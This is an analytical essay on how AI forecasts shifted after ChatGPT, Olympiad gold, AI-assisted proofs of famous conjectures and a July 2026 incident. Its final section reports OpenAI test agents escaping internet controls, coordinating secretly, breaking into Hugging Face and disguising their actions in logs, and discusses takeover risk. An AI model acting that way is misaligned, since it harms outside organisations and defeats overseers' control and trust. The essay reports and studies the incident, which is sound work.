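| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 50% chance | Years away | Every occupation, 50% chance |
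|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The organisers' first write-up gave 2059 for the 2022 survey, and some later accounts repeat that figure.

The date respondents gave for a 50% chance of AI doing every task moved one year in the six years before ChatGPT and 13 years in the 14 months around it. The second shift is a moderate update under Bayes' rule. In 2022 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies about 33% by 2047 on a straight line between those points. A year later they gave 50% by 2047. Going from 33% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2, half the strength of the month-long research project in the earlier example. The date for a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

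Forecasts for particular tasks barely changed. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecasts moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, which limits how much earlier the forecasts could move. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their overall expectations for AI more than their view of any one skill.

The surveyed researchers' view of the danger hardly changed. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power in both 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts, the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in the summer of 2022. It was 70% after ChatGPT's release. So most of the researchers who supported safety work had come to that view before ChatGPT's release, which usually gets the credit.

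The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that 10% of those invited replied. The forecast date for AI to do every task had moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power had doubled to 10%. This survey also came 14 months after the one before. If 14 months of AI progress now moves the forecast by five years, perhaps eight of the earlier 13 years were due to ChatGPT and GPT-4. This estimate is crude because 2024 had its own surprises, including OpenAI's first reasoning model.

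### How much of the shift is an artefact

Small changes in wording have large effects on these answers. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly, yet in 2023 the forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart. For each question, the organisers also asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance in 20 years. In the second group, the median chance was 30% after 20 years and took 40 years to reach 50%.

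The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, took medians where Grace and colleagues had taken means, and got 2073 from the 2023 data. Comparing that with the published figure of 2060 for 2022 would suggest that researchers had come to expect AGI later. Adamczewski has very little confidence that medians are the better choice, and recommends reporting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

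None of this explains the change between 2022 and 2023, because the wording and method were the same in both years. Grace and colleagues also compared only the respondents who had been asked to name a year, and the difference was still far too large to be chance. The occupations figure is less trustworthy. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. It is hard to think of anything between 2016 and 2022 that should have made researchers so much more pessimistic.

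A change in who answered is a better explanation, but it is unlikely to account for the full 13-year shift. The 2023 survey also went to researchers who had published at four more venues, yet the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave very similar answers to the rest. Region could matter more. In every survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia have expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who took it in North America, and in 2016 their forecasts were 30 and 74 years respectively. If the overall figure simply followed the mix of respondents, the Asian share would have had to rise by about 30 percentage points in little over a year to bring the date forward by 13 years, which is implausible.

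Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to how the surveys framed their questions and to funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its worry about AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that people underestimate the method, perhaps partly because the 2022 write-up was terse. Enthusiasts probably did not dominate the sample, since the invitations gave little detail about the subject and under 8% of the 2023 respondents had thought a lot about when AI would surpass people. Bias of this kind would affect both years, so it matters more to whether 2047 is a sensible date than to whether researchers changed their minds.

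Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents saw new AI systems and also saw famous colleagues announce that they were worried. The surveys can't separate the effects of the two on their answers. Asking the 2022 respondents to explain their new answers in 2023 would have helped.

### Metaculus moved earlier

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a modest version of the Turing test, do well in school mathematics and on Winograd schemas, and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a system that can pass as human during two hours of questioning by judges trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of expert knowledge and programming.

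The median for the easier question fell by more than ten years in the spring of 2022, to before 2030. Google had just published PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, and DeepMind had published Gato, a single network that could play games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. ChatGPT and GPT-4 lowered that median by only another year or two. The median for the harder question was near 2040 when ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues report a 2023 figure of 2039, which fits the start of that year. By May 2023, after GPT-4, the median had fallen to about 2032, and it had changed little by 2025, when it was 2031.

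The AI Impacts survey opened in June 2022, weeks after PaLM and Gato. Research papers had already led hobbyist forecasters to change their forecasts, while the researchers who write such papers still said 2060. The two groups answered different questions, and users who joined Metaculus after ChatGPT may have been more excited about AI than earlier users. But the order of events suggests that expertise in building AI does not make people quick to revise their forecasts about it.

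### People who said they had changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 so he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Days later he estimated, without much confidence, that it was 5 to 20 years away.

Hinton gave two reasons. GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a digital model can also learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which people can't do. GPT-4 was new evidence for the first reason, but the second had been true for decades, and Hinton had apparently not thought through its implications until then.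 His change of view, like that of the superforecasters whose estimates quadrupled over the same period, probably came partly from harder thinking prompted by events, and not only from the events themselves.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, said that using ChatGPT in early 2023 had changed his view of how soon the danger might come. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he and others had expected it to take decades or even centuries, and that he now thought it might take only a few years. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic, said in summer 2023 that he had expected human-level AI to be centuries away and that his beliefs were collapsing. LeCun kept his view, arguing that language models cannot plan and know too little about the physical world,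 and that better chatbots did not alter this. He had much the same expertise as Hinton and Bengio and saw the same systems, but they shortened their estimates by decades.

Politicians did not necessarily respond to the same evidence. Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had been struck by fake pictures of himself and by voice cloning, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to Biden's worries.

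### The response of 2023 and what became of it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. In May a one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*, 2026).

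On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. The summit came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, a similar delay to the ten months between the discovery of fission and Roosevelt setting up his uranium committee.

| What people set up in 2023 | What it did | What had become of it by 2026 |
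|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for a pause | Asked for six months without training larger models | No leading laboratory paused in response |
| US executive order | Made developers report very large training runs and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU agreed to co-operate on risks from frontier AI | Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with the emphasis moving from safety towards economic opportunity |
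| UK AI Safety Institute | Tests new models, often before release | The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still tests models |
| US AI Safety Institute | Planned tests and standards with the companies | The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| International scientific report | Reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments | Bengio still chairs it |

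The bodies that produce information have lasted better than the rules. The executive order rested on one president's authority, so the next president could revoke it. The two institutes survived by narrowing their work to what their new governments wanted, mainly testing for national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Whether the attention went to the right problems

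Shazeda Ahmed, who had studied the AI safety community with colleagues at Princeton, thought it did not. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), she argued that the Bletchley summit neglected harms AI was already causing, such as wrongly denied state benefits and asylum claims that failed because of bad translation, and focused on dangers hundreds of years away. She also noted that the executive order invoked the Defense Production Act, a law with real force, for powerful models, but offered only "standards" and "guidelines" for harms to workers and minorities.

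Her description of the dates is wrong. Hinton was talking about five to twenty years, and the ordinary researchers in the survey gave even odds by 2047. Her point about enforcement is right, and it looks stronger in hindsight because the British government said, when it renamed its institute, that the institute would not work on bias. AI researchers worry more often about nearer problems. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

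ChatGPT and GPT-4 were mostly evidence about capability. They showed that language models were improving faster than most experts had expected, and that outsiders had no good way to find out what the next one could do. Government institutes that test models address that second problem directly and were the best-targeted part of the response. The reporting rule was also sensibly targeted, because it covered models that did not exist yet. It applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times outsiders' estimates for GPT-4.

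The episode was much weaker evidence about extinction, the subject of the May statement and much of the discussion at Bletchley. A chatbot's good answers are little evidence of whether a far more capable system would escape control, and the survey respondents, whose median stayed at 5%, seem to have agreed. But anyone who already thought the danger was real had good reason to act sooner once the likely date moved 13 years closer. That called for more research on controlling advanced systems and for plans that a government could carry out quickly. The executive order required companies to hand over their safety test results, but it did not specify what the government would do if the results were bad.

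## Olympiad gold in 2025 and the mathematical results that followed

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems over two days for school students, and roughly one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. Years before any AI system came close, several forecasters recorded the chance that one would win gold by 2025. One of them also recorded how much a win would change his forecast of advanced AI. The surveys around ChatGPT's release did not include such a question.

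### A bet with the update written down

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, were debating how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. They looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), an AI system that existed before the contest had to earn gold within the contest's time limits in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% for scoring.

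They staked credibility instead of money. Whoever had given the actual outcome the higher probability would gain credit equal to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities:

If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If none does: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally would now give the winner twice as much weight as the loser. Christiano stopped recommending this update after a commenter objected that neither man had spent much time on the question.

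Christiano also said that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from 25% to about 40%. It would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump to superhuman AI, from 30% to 50%. Going from 25% to 40% takes a likelihood ratio of 2, so he regarded gold as moderate evidence. Silver or bronze would not have changed his estimates, since he thought those much more likely.

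He also said that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and had hardly any trend to extrapolate, so he thought a surprise gold would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete.

### July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in English. Three former Olympiad medallists marked them for OpenAI. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. The contest's coordinators had marked DeepMind's solutions, so its result is better verified than OpenAI's.

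The win was less sudden than the odds from 2022 suggest. In 2024 DeepMind's systems finished one point short of gold, although people had to translate the problems into formal language for them and some solutions took up to three days. A forecaster who followed the field should have made most of her upward revision by then.

Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. Before the contest, a participant in the prediction market that tracked it, Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had said that a credible public announcement would settle it. Christiano had separately given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither company's model solved that one, the sixth. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest had warned him that the gap between winning gold and solving the hardest problem was larger than his numbers implied,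 because a machine can reach gold on the more mechanical problems.

### What the tournament's forecasters had said

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

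| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these are not independent tests, because better language models drove them all. Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

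Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views on existential risk, so the tournament gives no reason to prefer either the worried forecasters' estimates of danger or the sceptics'.

### Whether gold changed anyone's forecast

Christiano does not seem to have published a new figure for 2040. Comparing one with his 40% would be a poor test anyway, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and reasoning models all appeared after he gave the 25%.

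The win could not settle an earlier disagreement about what gold would mean. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* said that little that was fundamental would remain once AI beat people at mathematics, and asked how winning such a bet could get anyone else to change their mind. A commenter gave a 30–35% chance of gold by an AI that had not trained on earlier contest questions, but denied that this would amount to beating people at mathematics, since proving a major theorem takes different abilities.

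Forecasts from just after July 2025 are more revealing. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI in August, within weeks of the announcements. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The panel's median expert, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Olympiad gold had evidently not persuaded many of these people that AI would soon succeed at research mathematics.

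### Why an early milestone need not bring AGI forward as much

A forecaster who in 2022 expected Olympiad gold in 2035 and AGI in 2050 would have seen gold arrive after three years instead of 13. If she had underestimated the pace of all AI progress by the same factor, she should now expect AGI about six and a half years after 2022, in 2028 or 2029. She should keep her 2050 date for AGI if she had misjudged only how hard Olympiad problems are for AI. Her new date depends on how much of the error she attributes to each cause.

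There is evidence for both. Progress was also faster than expected on the other three tests in the tournament, in programming, and in AI companies' revenue, which suggests that forecasters underestimated AI generally. But mathematics suits current methods unusually well, because a developer can check millions of attempted solutions automatically and train the model on the ones that work. Few jobs offer such clear feedback.

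Respondents to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 seem to have forecast mathematical progress and AGI separately. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, but the survey's combined forecast for AI doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The organisers combined answers differently from Todd, but the later date for mathematics still makes little sense, because proving theorems is one of the tasks. Respondents who were wrong by nearly three decades about the mathematics may therefore have been much less wrong about AGI.

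### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems, with answers a computer can check, that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. According to Todd, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

Those problems already had known answers, but in the same month OpenAI claimed a new result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related papers the same day, and a dispute over credit followed. On 20 November the pair announced a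 stronger solution.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that each one solved a well-known open problem. Other accounts put the number of significant results at 706. OpenAI supplied proofs for many of the results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and said the rest could contain errors.

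Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which takes one complex number and returns another. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

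### What mathematicians had checked by early December

The Riemann proof arrived as 17 million lines of Lean code with no full written explanation. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the famous problem. One day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on four grounds:

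- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version on 26 November. A 265-page account for human readers was still incomplete. Many newspapers had repeated Alpöge's claim to have a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke.

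| Result | Announced | State of checking in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score of 94% | By September | Settled, because the answers were known |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution | September | Todd wrote in late October that nobody had formally validated it and that this could take years |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Many have Lean proofs, but others still need experts to read them |
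| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean checkers accept it, but nobody fully understands it |

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years.

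### How slow checking weakens a sign

Mathematicians have good reason to wait for a claimed proof to be checked. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, then one of the most honoured mathematicians alive, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes a colleague who found it "incorrect, or at best far from complete".

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within three years. She thinks AI has a 60% chance of proving some famous conjecture this year if AGI is near and a 15% chance if it is not, so a confirmed proof would raise her estimate to 50%. But she also thinks that if there is no real proof, there is a 30% chance that a credible company will announce a mistaken one. The probability of an announcement is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 72%, if AGI is near, and 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30, or 40.5%, if it is not. This lowers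 the likelihood ratio from 4 to about 1.8, so an announcement raises her estimate only to 31%. She would reach 50% only after the proof had been checked, and if that takes two years, most of her three-year window will have passed.

Lean removed nearly all of this delay for the Riemann proof, but a Common Dreams article still called the claim unverified after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it.

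A forecaster also needs to know how much of the work AI did, and Lean can't check that. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards a promising approach and that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he has not released his prompts or the cost of the computing power. A proof that needed six weeks of guidance from a leading number theorist is weaker evidence about AGI than one Claude could have found alone. The quality of the ideas matters too. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it should require new mathematics. Until people understand the proof, they can't tell how much of it is new or who contributed the new parts.

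### Whether Riemann was a canary

After the announcement, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that people had named it in advance. The evidence for this is limited. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But Bostrom, a philosopher, used the example to show how an innocent goal could lead to disaster, not to propose a test of whether AGI is near. Neither Etzioni's canaries nor those of Cremer and Whittlestone include the hypothesis. Yudkowsky himself came closer to naming it in December 2024, when he told people to imagine how they would feel on hearing that AI had proved it, and to feel that way immediately, since the news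 was coming.

He now argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that this ability barely extends beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the hardest theorem and still struggle to plan a wedding. The disagreement depends on how much of AI research has a definite test. It is easy to measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but not which question deserves a year of work. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected choosing questions to be the hardest part of the job for AI.

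Few people had expected the proof so soon:

- A week before it, forecasters on Metaculus expected the solution in 2035, though some of them had probably not updated their entries for months.
- In October Tao suggested that people working with AI might manage it by 2050.
- Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of 2026.
- In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that a proof would appear by the end of 2026. He won with about six weeks to spare.

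The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected several of these forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the date surprised him but hardly changed his views, because the earlier results had already changed them. That is reasonable if the results share a cause, and they partly do. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October.

Within days, the probability on one prediction market that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought the market had overreacted. The Riemann proof may not have been the only cause of the rise. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up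 for P versus NP.

### Who underestimated progress

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts four weeks before the Riemann proof. His scoring includes LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
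| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
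| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

On both tests, Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's but still too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months took six to 18. Overall, events moved at 70–90% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, making it one of the more accurate predictions, though it underestimated revenue.

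Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a high score than it looks.

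His list favours test scores and revenue, which rose quickly. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI's capabilities more than its effects on the wider economy. That matters for anyone who defines AGI by its economic effects, as Newman does.

The Riemann proof drew a political response within days, mostly from people who already wanted political action. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to change course, without saying that Meta would slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, which he had already proposed in a bill in September. Jacob Tsimerman, Alpöge's former adviser and a recent winner of the Fields Medal, has moved from mathematics into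 AI safety.

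## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the response to it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. AI agents running on those models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and worked together without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to attack it.

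Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The incident bears on how dangerous advanced AI is and, separately, on how near AGI is.

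### What the break-in was evidence of

The break-in is strong evidence that a leading AI company can lose control of its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

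OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists what she had been wrong about. She had expected to find only a few agents, but about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been in contact, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some tried to disguise their actions in records that people might read. She writes that, compared with the cheating AI systems showed six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also thinks that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.

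A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and found secrecy useful. OpenAI's analysis gives this some support, because 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were therefore persisting at tasks that may have been impossible. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because companies will keep giving agents difficult tasks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the agents remained active inside OpenAI's network until the 19th. Cotra therefore can't rule out that the agents later became better at hiding what they did.

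The break-in is much weaker evidence that AGI is near. The agents divided up work, kept at it for days and found previously unknown security flaws, which should surprise anyone who thought agents could manage only short tasks. But hacking, like mathematics, suits current methods because a computer can check whether an attempt worked. The agents also showed poor judgement. Most already had the answers they needed and carried on because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, so the attack gained them nothing. They succeeded partly because OpenAI's controls were weak, which has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

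Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within three years a 20% chance. She thinks such a break-in has a 50% chance of happening this year if AGI is near and 30% if it is not, so the break-in should raise her estimate to about 29%. Suppose she also gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI companies cannot reliably contain their most capable agents. If she thinks a break-in has a 50% chance when that claim is true and 5% when it is false, her estimate should rise to about 71%. Cotra's reaction fits this pattern. She wrote that she still expects very rapid progress in capabilities, so the incident changed her view of how agents behave more than her view of how fast they are improving.

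Forecasters had named something similar in advance. One question in the study by McCaslin and colleagues was whether developers would try, by 2050, to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power by, for example, hacking. OpenAI did lock away the model mainly responsible, but the agents were seeking a test score, and it is arguable whether that counts as seeking power. The superforecasters in that study had also said a confirmed case of AI deception would roughly triple their probability of extinction. The disguised records may be such a case, so a new survey of the same people could test whether they update as they predicted. Paul Christiano published new forecasts in November, but these followed METR's report on Anthropic, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of the break-in.

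### The dispute over warning shots

Long before the break-in, people who worried about AI disagreed about whether a frightening failure like this one would make governments act firmly. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that it was unlikely to.

Soares based his argument on COVID-19, which killed millions of people, cost trillions of dollars, and should have been warning enough about dangerous pathogens. One obvious response was to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or deadly to study them. This should have been fairly easy because governments fund much of the research and few companies profit from it, yet by 2022 governments had done little. AI companies have far more money and influence behind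 them, so he expected a warning about AI to achieve even less.

He considered two replies. One was that AI might need a different kind of government action, which would make pandemics a poor guide. The other was that a government's response might depend on the seniority of the officials who argue for a sensible one. A reader of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* on the EA Forum offered a third, that an incident might lead the main laboratories to slow down without any change in policy, perhaps giving safety researchers a couple of extra years.

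The record on gain-of-function research has also become more mixed since Soares wrote. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. It took a new administration, many of whose supporters blamed a laboratory leak for the pandemic. Soares was right that the warning did not produce a quick response, but it did help to bring about this suspension.

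Warning shots could also backfire, because governments and investors who see how powerful AI has become may put more money into it. And people may be unprepared for them. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an EA Forum post, argued that almost nobody was planning what to do after one, especially an ambiguous one.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists have studied why some disasters change the law and others don't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three processes in American government that run largely independently:

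- Officials come to see some condition as a problem.
- Specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants them.
- The political mood changes with elections, public opinion and pressure from organised groups.

A policy window is a short period in which advocates can bring together a recognised problem, a proposal and political support. A shocking event can open one, but the law changes only if a worked-out proposal exists and politicians are willing to adopt it. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough.

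In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. One of his main examples is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989. Congress had already argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, so it had bills to draw on when it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

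The break-in only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden and revealed the possibility of much greater harm, but the public learned about it in stages, from Hugging Face's notice in July to the full reports at the end of August. Hugging Face, the victim, also did not campaign for action. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's disclosure that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists being visceral among the conditions for an effective warning, and this incident produced nothing like the sight of oil-covered birds after a spill. OpenAI's customers lost no data and noticed no interruption.

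Soares predicts that even a clear warning will change little, whereas Kingdon's account implies that its effect can depend heavily on which government is in power.

### From July to early December

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclose the break-in | Disclosure |
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Bill |
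| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations during tests | Disclosure |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | Company decision |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | Disclosure |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some higher-risk training | Company decision |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic | Public warning |
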